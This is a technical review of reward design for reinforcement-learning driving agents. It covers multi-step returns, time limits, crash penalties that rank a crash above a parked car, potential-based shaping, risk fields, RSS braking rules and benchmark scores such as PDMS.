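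In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested two agents on a simulated combination lock. At each of up to 4,096 positions, the agent had to choose the correct action from two options, and a mistake sent it back to the start. It lost a point at every step until it finished, and rewards were not discounted. As the lock grew longer, the agent that learned from one step at a time got worse faster than the one that used 64-step returns.

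Both agents matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A designer who watched only the training error would have missed the problem. Larger networks and slower learning rates gave little or no improvement.

Park and colleagues then tried four standard algorithms on difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. None solved all four tasks. Networks of up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but weren't enough to master them. Using n-step returns gave substantial gains on many tasks, but still no method solved every task completely.

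The main weakness of n-step returns is that the value they give an action depends partly on what the agent did next in the recording. Suppose an agent brakes correctly for a stopped van and two seconds later swerves into a barrier for no reason. A 30-step return counts the crash penalty against the braking. A one-step update doesn't, because it assumes the agent will act as well as it can from the next state onwards.

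Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, measured this trade-off in a maze that takes a simulated humanoid robot thousands of steps to cross. One-step learning never succeeded. The success rate rose to 38.4% with 4-step returns but fell to 6.1% with 64-step returns. No reward in the task was positive, so the true values could not exceed zero, but in 14 of 15 runs the one-step agent's average value estimate rose above zero and grew to more than 900.

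The researchers' own method keeps the one-step update and adds a check over longer stretches. The check is based on the rule that acting optimally from now on should be worth at least as much as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. When the estimates break this rule, training corrects them. With stretches of 64 steps, the robot succeeded 75.7% of the time. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the rule holds only on average, so applying it to individual recordings introduces a bias. The method still did at least as well as one-step learning when the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions.

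Long returns can also obscure the effects of decisions that matter within a second or two. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed 3-step horizon prevents the agent from finding the best behaviour, and argues for choosing the horizon to fit the situation. A driving agent may need to connect an early lane choice to a distant queue and still time its braking precisely.

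Wang and colleagues vary the discount factor instead. A small network chooses a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. A network trained only to reduce errors in the value estimates could do so by making the agent ignore the future, so they train it to make one-step estimates agree with returns measured over several steps. They tested this in a simulated robot task that counts safety violations as costs. With one learning algorithm, the average cost fell from 52.5 to 29.4 and the reward rose slightly. With another, the average cost fell from 51.3 to 41.8 and the reward rose by about a sixth. The results varied widely between runs (the 52.5 average had a standard deviation of about 41), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

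All these experiments on multi-step returns and variable discounting used simulated robots or puzzles. The same mechanism applies to a collision penalty in driving, but a driving agent must also cope with other road users and with crashes that almost never happen.

### Time limits

Most training drives end after a fixed time, which can shorten an agent's effective horizon whatever the value of γ. Suppose an episode ends after 20 seconds, and at 18 seconds the car begins an approach that would end in a crash at 21. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a true ending, it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, so the agent receives no penalty for the dangerous approach.

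The usual remedy is to use the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, as if the drive had continued, and to set the future value to zero only at real endings such as a collision or arrival. Knox and colleagues suspect that most driving researchers do this, but they rarely had the information to check. Even with this correction, the agent can't learn about hazards that always take longer to develop than an episode lasts.

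LeTS-Drive, an agent that learns to drive through crowds, does not discount future rewards, but each drive is limited to 120 seconds. Its designers exclude drives that run out of time from the value estimates. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes the estimates somewhat optimistic, since the agent never learns from its slowest drives.

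## How reward weights and shaping terms can favour risky driving

Removing discounting doesn't remove the incentive to take risks. For example, a car might drive for 60 seconds at a time, earn up to 1 point per 0.1-second step for speed, and lose 100 points if it crashes. It earns 600 points at the speed limit and 540 at 10% below the limit. If crashes happen on average halfway through a drive, each one reduces the return by about 400 points, made up of the 100-point penalty and about 300 points of lost speed reward. Driving at the limit has the higher expected return unless it causes a crash in more than 15% of drives. For slowing down to have the higher expected return when it prevents only one crash in 10,000 drives, the penalty would have to be about 600,000 points.

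This calculation assumes that every drive lasts the same amount of time. On a fixed route, a reward proportional to speed adds up to the same total however fast the car goes, because speed multiplied by time is distance. Any incentive to drive faster must then come from another source, such as discounting, a deadline or a small penalty for every step.

### Rewards that rank a crash above a parked car

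Knox and colleagues checked whether published rewards had weights this lopsided. Their survey, first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten in detail. One test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate undiscounted returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

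One of the seven is the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017:

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route since the last step, in metres, and Δv is the change in speed, in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues worked out three returns for a 1 km route, with a speed of 60 km/h:

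- A successful drive earns 1,000 for progress and 3 for speed, a total of 1,003.
- A drive that ends in a crash halfway earns 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the damage, a total of 501.
- A parked car earns 0.

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. An agent that crashes also loses the 500 points it would have earned on the rest of the route, but this incentive to avoid crashing weakens as the car nears its destination. Ten metres from the end, the agent loses only about 12 points by crashing.

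The table gives the same three returns for six of the nine rewards. The routes and units differ, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

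(For LeTS-Drive's crash, the survey's appendix prints −516, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and the survey's later results match that figure.)

CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting another vehicle but gives 60 points per step at 60 km/h, so the car recovers the lost points in less than 0.2 seconds at that speed.

Success has the highest return in every row, so an agent that can drive safely still has a reason to do so. The wrong ranking matters when a safe trip is impossible, for example because the road is too icy. An agent with any of the first four rewards then earns more by setting off and crashing than by staying where it is.

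### How much risk a reward accepts

LeTS-Drive and Isele and colleagues' agent have rewards that rank the parked car above the crash, but this doesn't show that they demand safe driving. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an indifference point for each, which is the success rate p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

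For Isele and colleagues' left turn, this gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The agent earns more reward by attempting the turn than by never moving, as long as it crashes in fewer than 16.5% of attempts. At that rate, it completes about five turns for every crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so an agent that crashes every 0.11 km earns as much reward as one that never moves.

That figure is for a junction with a clear view and a 20-second time limit. Where objects blocked the view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds, so an agent that never moved lost 3 points instead of 1. With the other returns unchanged, the acceptable crash rate rises to about 35%. Their agent that could only wait or go crashed in 28–37% of those runs, which is close to that limit.

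LeTS-Drive has the most cautious of the nine rewards. Its indifference point is a 96% success rate on trips of about 40 metres, or one crash per kilometre. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the US by multiplying the usual rate for that age group by 37. The crash rate at LeTS-Drive's indifference point is 2,000 times that estimate, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. One of the nine was for a racing game, which the researchers say shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards.

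The exact figures depend on how one scores the parked car. LeTS-Drive's parked car loses 120 points because the reward deducts 0.1 points per step until the time limit. If staying parked scored 0 instead, it would beat even a successful drive, and the agent would have no reason to set off. The seven failures would still be failures under this scoring, because in each of them the drive that ends in a crash earns more than 0.

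Correcting these weights takes a very large crash penalty. In the comparison with LeTS-Drive, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. Under the CARLA reward, a car with that crash rate would earn about 2 million points between crashes, so the penalty would have to be about 2 million points before the agent scored higher by staying parked.

One objection to a penalty this large is that an agent that crashes often at first may learn to stand still, as described in the previous section. An agent that crashed on every second trip early in training would lose about a million points per trip on average.

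Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think the penalty should stay low permanently. A given penalty discourages driving less as the agent improves, so one mild enough for a beginner is too mild for a competent driver. They suggest starting with an agent that can already drive reasonably well, or setting the final penalty to reflect real-world risk and building up to it from a small one. The second suggestion resembles Steinecker and colleagues' gradually rising penalties. Knox and colleagues didn't test either suggestion on the rewards they criticized.

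They also propose expressing every term in money, so designers don't have to weigh metres against collisions by hand. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone costs $11.60, which a designer can compare with the cost of fuel or a late arrival.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

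Many of the reward functions in the survey also encourage particular ways of driving. Knox and colleagues found such reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. Some designers penalized lane changes or any steering away from straight ahead, and others gave a bonus for overtaking. The encouraged habits often accompany good driving, but they can conflict with safety. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

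Eight of the ten papers that the researchers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the outcome the designers wanted. All eight research teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This process can remove faults that show up in the designers' tests, but the same reward may fail in situations they never tried.

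There is a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add this term to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The term pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted terms add up to

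[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank.

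A potential-based gap term could set the potential Φ to −10 when the headway is below one second and to 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the agent loses 10 points when it closes in on the vehicle ahead, loses nothing more while it stays close, and regains the 10 points when it drops back. With an ordinary gap term that deducts 1 point per 0.1-second step, the agent would lose 50 points for five seconds of tailgating and would not regain them by dropping back. That loss depends on how long the car follows closely, so the ordinary term can change which policy is best.

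An ordinary speed term gives the agent points for as long as the car keeps moving, whereas a potential based on speed gives points for accelerating and subtracts them when the car slows down. The speed term in the CARLA reward is close to the second kind because it depends only on changes in speed. But the reward doesn't reset the potential to zero when the episode ends, so a car that crashes at 60 km/h keeps the 3 points it gained by accelerating.

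If the car crashes while tailgating, resetting the potential gives back its 10 points at the moment of impact. The shaping term therefore adds nothing to the total penalty for crashing, so the collision penalty has to provide all the deterrence.

Potential-based shaping can still help an agent to anticipate danger, because it gives feedback when the car enters a risky state rather than only when it crashes. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that it is equivalent to choosing the agent's initial value estimates, so it can speed up learning but can't repair a reward that accepts too much risk. Adding it to Isele and colleagues' reward would leave the best policy unchanged. The proof of this covers only the best possible policy, which may differ from the one the agent has learned when training stops.

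A designer may want to change the best policy. In the earlier tailgating example, Braoui and colleagues' headway term gave the agent a reason to drop back to a safer distance. A term like that is part of the goal, so the designer has to weigh it against the collision penalty and check what behaviour it rewards in unusual situations.

### Fewer terms and far more practice

Another response is to remove most of the shaping terms and give the agent enough practice to learn good driving on its own. Jaeger and colleagues took this approach in CaRL (2025). Khanzada and Kwon (2025) explain in *Driving Beyond Privilege* that the agent is rewarded mainly for completing the route, and that serious infractions end the drive or bring a heavy penalty. CaRL outperformed earlier agents trained with carefully tuned shaping, and it could get better driving scores than agents trained directly on those scores.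 One explanation is that an agent with many small rewards can settle into mediocre driving that satisfies most of them, while an agent rewarded only for progress has to keep improving.

GigaFlow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) was trained on much more driving. It uses self-play, in which copies of the same agent drive many of the cars and learn from their interactions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that, in a long self-play test, it drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

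GigaFlow is evidence for training at scale, but not for using a reward with few terms. *TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator that adopts GigaFlow's reward, combines a bonus for reaching the goal with terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed and reversing, among others. GigaFlow also gives each simulated driver different reward weights and includes them in that driver's observation, so the same network learns many driving styles.

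Sisask and colleagues built a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Each agent earns 0.25 points per waypoint and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 15 metres per second, an agent with C = 1 loses as much as it earns from ten waypoints, while an agent with C = 0.1 loses as much as it earns from one. A careful agent shares the road with others that lose little by crashing, so it has an incentive to anticipate mistakes.

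The agent learned some anticipation even though the reward had no penalty for passing a stop sign. The penalty was missing because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. When the researchers reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, they found that the agent generally stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the violations it had nobody to yield to, in 24% it yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

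The red-light penalty had a worse side effect, as it encouraged a more dangerous way of running the light. The penalty applied when a car crossed a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the agent drove around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues call this reward hacking, while Knox and colleagues prefer to call it a loophole, since the agent is correctly maximizing a flawed reward.

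Their agents scored 17–30 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, while GigaFlow scored 92–99. Most of the gap came from traffic rules and navigation. Of their two agents, the one that avoided collisions better hit other road users about as rarely as GigaFlow did.

### Simple and complex rewards side by side

Distelzweig and colleagues compared a short reward with a long one by training two agents with the same network for 100 billion steps each, or about 317 years of driving. The short reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The long one added terms for comfort, speed, lane position and reversing. Neither had a time-to-collision (TTC) term.

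Each agent rarely caused collisions when copies of itself drove the other cars. In traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard set of car-following rules, the short-reward agent's collision rate was about ten times higher, and more training didn't steadily reduce it. The long-reward agent had the same problem, but worse. This suggests that the agents learned to predict drivers like those they trained with, and that neither a longer reward nor more training was enough to make them handle other kinds of drivers.

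The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of terms, because the collision penalty was also six times larger in the long reward. But another result from the same researchers suggests that a reward with too few terms can leave an agent with small safety margins. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, an agent trained with the short reward scored 63 out of 100 for TTC, while PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 94.

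They also varied the reward weights of a single agent that, like GigaFlow, receives them as part of its observation. In its normal setting, this agent loses 0.1 points per step when TTC falls below 3 seconds, and it caused collisions in 3.7% of test drives. With the TTC threshold set to zero, it caused collisions in 4.8% of drives and drove 0.74 metres per second faster. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the collision rate by a similar amount, to 4.9%. However, the researchers changed only the weights that the agent observed and did not train a new agent without the TTC term.

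*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, takes a middle course. Its reinforcement-learning agent, DriveRL, loses 1 point for a collision and at least 2 for leaving the road, and either one ends the drive. Reaching the goal earns 0.5 points. At every other step, the agent earns

(1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆

The six scores lie between 0 and 1 and cover TTC, comfort, speeding, the kerb, the lane's centre line and crossing into other lanes. Because the formula multiplies them, five high scores can't make up for a low one. If the TTC score is 0.2 and the others are perfect, the reward for that step is 20% of the maximum, whereas averaging the six scores would give 87%. The reward has no term for going faster, so the agent gains nothing from speed except an earlier arrival.

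The parked-car test gives mixed results for this reward. Over a training run of 110 steps without discounting, a perfect drive earns 1.5 points, standing still in the lane earns 1 (assuming full marks on all six scores), and a crash halfway earns −0.5. The reward ranks these outcomes correctly, but the agent still earns more on average by setting off than by standing still if it crashes in fewer than a quarter of its drives.

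DriveRL drives much more safely than that, with nuPlan collision scores of 97–99 out of 100. The indifference point measures how much risk an agent maximizing the reward would accept if it had no safer way to reach the goal. It doesn't predict how often a well-trained agent will crash when a safe route is available.

DriveRL trained for the equivalent of about 330 years in 21 hours, and some of that training included sudden hazards. The simulator marked 3% of the vehicles close ahead of the agent as possible emergency brakers. At every 0.2-second step, each of these had a 5% chance of braking to a stop at up to 10 metres per second squared. Emergency braking is rare in recorded traffic, so the simulator gives the agent far more experience than recordings would of gaps that look comfortable but turn out to be too short.

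The Xiaomi team didn't compare its reward with a simpler one, but in a separate experiment it added a penalty for running red lights. The penalty cut violations from 3.9% to 2.0% of scenes, but all six nuPlan scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations. A designer who chose between the two rewards by nuPlan score would have picked the one that led to more red-light violations.

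Khanzada and Kwon tried to combine the benefits of dense and sparse rewards. They first trained a "teacher" agent on a dense reward for keeping its lane, making progress and avoiding collisions. The teacher also learned a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. They then trained a "student" on a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. To pass on the teacher's knowledge of how the road works without its driving habits, they made the student keep its own world model close to the teacher's but didn't have it copy the teacher's actions or value estimates.

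In relative terms, the student's success rate on unfamiliar routes was about 23% higher than the teacher's in lane following and up to 27 times higher in overtaking. A ratio that large means the teacher succeeded in fewer than 4% of those overtaking attempts, so the result reflects how badly the dense reward generalized as much as how well the student drove.

The student's reward also gives 0 for both a crash and a parked car, so any chance of success makes setting off worthwhile, however likely a crash is. The success rates don't show this weakness, and the experiments did little to test it. The lane-following routes had no other traffic, and the overtaking routes had one scripted car that swayed slightly as the agent approached.

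### What the driving benchmarks leave out

High scores on nuPlan are weak evidence that an agent anticipates hazards. On a widely used set of 1,118 scenarios with IDM traffic, *DriveZero* lists scores of 93.1 for CaRL, 93.8 for GigaFlow and 94.3 for DriveRL. PDM-Closed scores 92.1, although it assumes that other vehicles will keep their current velocity. The same assumption makes TTC react late when the vehicle ahead brakes.

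Distelzweig and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 recorded scenes with merges, blocked lanes and crossing traffic. In IDM traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 24 out of 100 and their short-reward agent scored 45. Pushing into traffic helped the agent reach its goal where PDM-Closed got stuck, so the higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better foresight.

Practice with sudden hazards may not raise a benchmark score. When the Xiaomi team trained a self-play version of DriveRL with emergency braking and two other disturbances, the agent's average nuPlan score fell from 93.1 to 92.3. The experiment doesn't separate the three disturbances, but the IDM drivers in this test seldom brake without a visible reason, so an agent gains little by preparing for it.

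These tests also give the planner the positions of surrounding vehicles, including those that a real car's sensors couldn't detect. An agent could therefore score well without learning to slow down for a van that might be hiding a queue of traffic.

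## Adding predicted risk to the reward

Designers can add a penalty for predicted danger to the reward, so that the agent loses reward as soon as an accident becomes likely. They usually want this penalty to change which policy is optimal, so they can't use potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The prediction can be as crude as a rule that the edge of the road is dangerous, or as detailed as a simulation of the next four seconds.

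### Penalties for risky states

The crudest method deducts points in states that often lead to accidents. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in CarRacing, a simple simulator in which the agent sees a car from above and drives it around a track with obstacles. The reward at each step is

r = r_exp + r_obs + r_risk + r_alive

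The first term rewards the agent for reaching a new part of the track. The second deducts 600 points for hitting an obstacle, and the last deducts 1 point at every step. The risk term applies when the car strays to the edge of the track or onto the grass, where it can still recover.

The researchers trained three standard algorithms with a risk penalty of 1 point and again with a penalty of 200, then tested each agent in 1,000 runs. The table lists the results for the small penalty first.

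| Algorithm | Times out of the track | Times close to the edge | Average survival per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 → 0 | 47 → 42 | 1.6 s → 1.7 s |
| DDPG | 771 → 769 | 3,172 → 3,156 | 1.3 s → 1.3 s |
| PPO | 721 → 5 | 5,323 → 3,177 | 1.7 s → 3.7 s |

Only PPO improved much. DQN never left the track with either reward, and DDPG left it almost as often as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that PPO is especially sensitive to the new terms because of how it updates its policy, but they didn't test this.

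The larger penalty may not explain PPO's improvement. The researchers also raised the reward for reaching new track from 1 to 1.4 points and the maximum length of a training episode from 700 steps (14 seconds) to 1,200 (24 seconds). They argue that short episodes make an agent short-sighted, because an episode can end before a car that cuts diagonally across the track runs off it. The longer episodes could therefore account for some or all of the improvement.

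### A worst-case rule for braking

A fixed penalty for being near a hazard doesn't depend on the car's speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye that takes speed into account. The RSS rule for following another car is based on the hardest braking that a driver can reasonably expect from the car ahead.

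Suppose the leader, travelling at speed v_f, brakes as hard as a_max. The follower, travelling at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate by up to a_acc in that time. It then brakes at a_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

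In an earlier example, two cars travelled 15 metres apart, both at 30 m/s, and time-to-collision (TTC) was infinite. Suppose the follower takes one second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The rule then requires a gap of 60 metres, so the 15-metre gap is too short, although TTC indicates no danger.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower never hits the leader from behind if it responds in this way whenever the gap is too small. The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than a_max. A van that crashes into a queue breaks this assumption because it stops far more abruptly than its brakes would allow. Setting a_max to infinity would cover that case by removing the last term, but the required gap would grow to 116 metres. The researchers reject this setting because it treats every car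 ahead as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

### Risk fields

RSS classifies a gap as safe or dangerous, but a reward is more useful if it changes gradually. A risk field makes this possible by assigning a risk value to every point around the car. In an early version by Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, every nearby obstacle or vehicle produces a field, and the driving risk is the strength of that field at the car's predicted future position.

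Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, gives a simple formula for the risk that another vehicle creates at a given point:

R = exp(−d²/2σ²) · (1 + λΔv)

Here d is the distance from the point to the vehicle, and Δv is the relative speed. The constant σ sets how far the risk extends, and λ sets how much the relative speed adds to it. With σ = 10 metres, the risk at 10 metres is 61% of its maximum, and at 20 metres it is 14%. The reward subtracts the risk around the car or along a path it might take.

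Distance alone is a poor measure of danger on a road. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes older artificial potential fields for treating all sides of a car alike, although the front faces more danger, and for leaving out the direction of moving objects. In *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) include a risk field in the reward that also accounts for vehicle weight, because a collision with a lorry does more harm than one with a car.

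Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use an ellipse whose size depends on speed. The penalty is

P_risk = [((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−P)

Here, dₓ and d_y are the distances between the centres of the two vehicles, along and across the road. Subtracting cₓ and c_y, which are half the vehicles' combined length and width, gives the gaps between them. The radii rₓ and r_y are the clearances the agent should keep, and the exponents control how sharply the penalty falls.

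When one car follows another, rₓ is the RSS distance. With the researchers' settings, this is 7.4 metres when both cars travel at 6 metres per second and 9.7 metres when the obstacle ahead is stationary. If only the gap along the road counts, the penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. The agent can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing down well before a crash.

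A second ellipse of fixed size maintains a minimum clearance at low speed. For vehicles on crossing paths, a penalty based on time to collision (TTC) replaces the speed-dependent ellipse. The two penalties have equal weight, and only the road user that poses the highest risk contributes to the reward.

The researchers also rank the objectives. The episode ends when the agent crashes, leaves the road or reaches the goal, and the reward for that step depends only on which of these happened. At other steps, progress and risk each have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. The agent also loses 1 point for breaking a traffic rule. The reward at these steps is still a weighted sum, so progress can offset risk. At the top speed of 6 metres per second, the agent gains 1 point per step for progress and loses only about 0.4 for following at half the desired clearance.

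Tests of the reward in the CARLA driving simulator used junctions that had no traffic lights and that the agent hadn't seen in training. The table compares the reward with and without the risk term. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
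| 75% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

This is better evidence than the CarRacing experiment because the agents had the same network and amount of training. The risk term clearly reduced collisions, but extra road exits cancelled out 38% to 54% of that reduction. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. The extra exits may happen because the field surrounds vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, so swerving away from a car lowers the risk penalty even if it takes the agent towards the verge.

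### Learning which places are riskier

The numbers in a risk field have no natural scale. A designer may be sure that a spot where two paths cross is more dangerous than an empty lane without knowing whether it is twice or ten times as dangerous. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train their model, DRiF, on comparisons of risk.

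For each recorded moment, the researchers sample 300 points on a map of the surroundings and form pairs. Rules sort the points into three classes. The most dangerous are those where the car and another road user would be at the same time. Next come those where their paths cross at different times, and then those that another road user will occupy. Within a class, a more detailed score decides which point is riskier. The network outputs a risk r̂ for each point and learns by minimizing

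max(0, m − y(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ))

Here y is 1 if the first point is riskier and −1 if the second is. The loss is zero when the network ranks the pair correctly by at least the margin m.

DRiF learns to drive by imitating an expert, and the risk comparisons are an extra training task rather than a reward. When both models used four camera frames, DRiF collided on 35 of the 220 CARLA routes in Bench2Drive, compared with 50 for the strongest earlier model. It also drove slightly faster relative to the surrounding traffic. With a single frame, DRiF collided on 56 routes and the earlier model on 45, so the benefit appeared only when the input showed how the scene was changing.

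When Tian and colleagues trained the network on comparisons, it succeeded on 75.9% of routes, versus 70.5% when they trained it to reproduce the numerical risk scores. Without the risk task, it succeeded on only 45.5%, but that drop probably overstates the value of risk training, because the earlier model also had no risk task and succeeded on 69.1%.

To use such a ranking in a reward, a designer would still have to decide how much progress a given amount of risk is worth. Adding the same number to every predicted risk would leave the training loss unchanged, so the ranking doesn't even show which value means zero risk.

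### Scoring the next few seconds

A risk field can also cover the future positions of other road users. *Fusing speculated risk into reinforcement learning-based autonomous driving decision-making for mixed traffic* (Cai et al., 2026) builds one from the current scene and the predicted paths of pedestrians and vehicles. The reward combines this risk with efficiency. In two CARLA scenarios, a straight road and a junction without signals, the agent outperformed methods based on rules or on present risk alone.

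A more common approach is to score a complete plan. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded driving, introduced the predictive driver model score (PDMS) for this purpose. A planner receives sensor data from one moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

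All five parts lie between 0 and 1:

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't.
- EP is the car's progress as a fraction of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could achieve safely.
- TTC is 0 if time-to-collision falls below a threshold at any step, assuming that the car keeps its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
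- C measures comfort from acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

A crash with another vehicle scores 0, a parked car with a clear road ahead scores 7/12, or 0.58, and a perfect drive scores 1. These outcomes are in the right order, unlike in most of the rewards surveyed by Knox and colleagues. But a planner that maximizes the expected score would still choose a drive that ends either perfectly or in a crash over staying parked, unless the chance of a crash exceeded 42%. A drive with full progress that fails the TTC check scores the same as staying parked.

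Researchers now use PDMS to train planners as well as to test them. In *GRAVA* (2026), reinforcement learning on driving outcomes raised a planner's PDMS from 82.1 to 90.5 out of 100. PDMS covers only four seconds of driving, so a gain like this does not show that a planner can anticipate later hazards.

*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how the reward affects the result. Its planner proposes eight waypoints over four seconds, and two smaller networks correct the positions and headings. In training, the networks produce eight versions of each correction, and those that score better than the others become more likely. The corrections raised PDMS from 86.5 to 88.8.

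The researchers then added a bonus for progress to the training reward:

R′ = PDMS + λ · EP(2 − EP)

The bonus applies only if the other four parts of the score are perfect. With λ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the planners scored 88.738, 88.749, 88.840 and 88.720, a range of about 0.1 points. When the *NAVSIM* team trained another planner three times with different random seeds, its scores ranged from 83.3 to 84.4. The differences between the four λ values are therefore too small to justify preferring any of them.

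Extra safety penalties didn't help either. Ma and colleagues subtracted up to 2 more points for collisions and for leaving the road, in separate training runs for the position and heading networks. In testing, the average of the collision and off-road costs rose from 0.0567 to 0.0575 with the position penalty and 0.0585 with the heading penalty. With the heading penalty, scenes with a collision fell from 204 to 201 out of 12,146, but scenes in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. PDMS already gives most of these failures a score of 0, so the original reward may have discouraged them about as strongly as this kind of training allows.

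### When other drivers react

A forecast can be wrong because other people respond to what the agent does. Suppose an agent joins a motorway at 20 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25. If both keep their speed, they collide in four seconds. In practice the other driver will usually ease off and the agent will speed up. A reward based on a constant-speed forecast penalizes this ordinary merge, and an agent trained on it may wait for a much larger gap than it needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly say that a self-driving car would block traffic if its lane changes were never allowed to affect anyone else.

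Replaying recorded traffic has a similar flaw, since a recorded driver can't brake for the agent. PDMS also doesn't count it as the agent's fault when another car hits it from behind. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that this gives little importance to what happens behind the car, so a planner may not be penalized for pulling out too close in front of someone.

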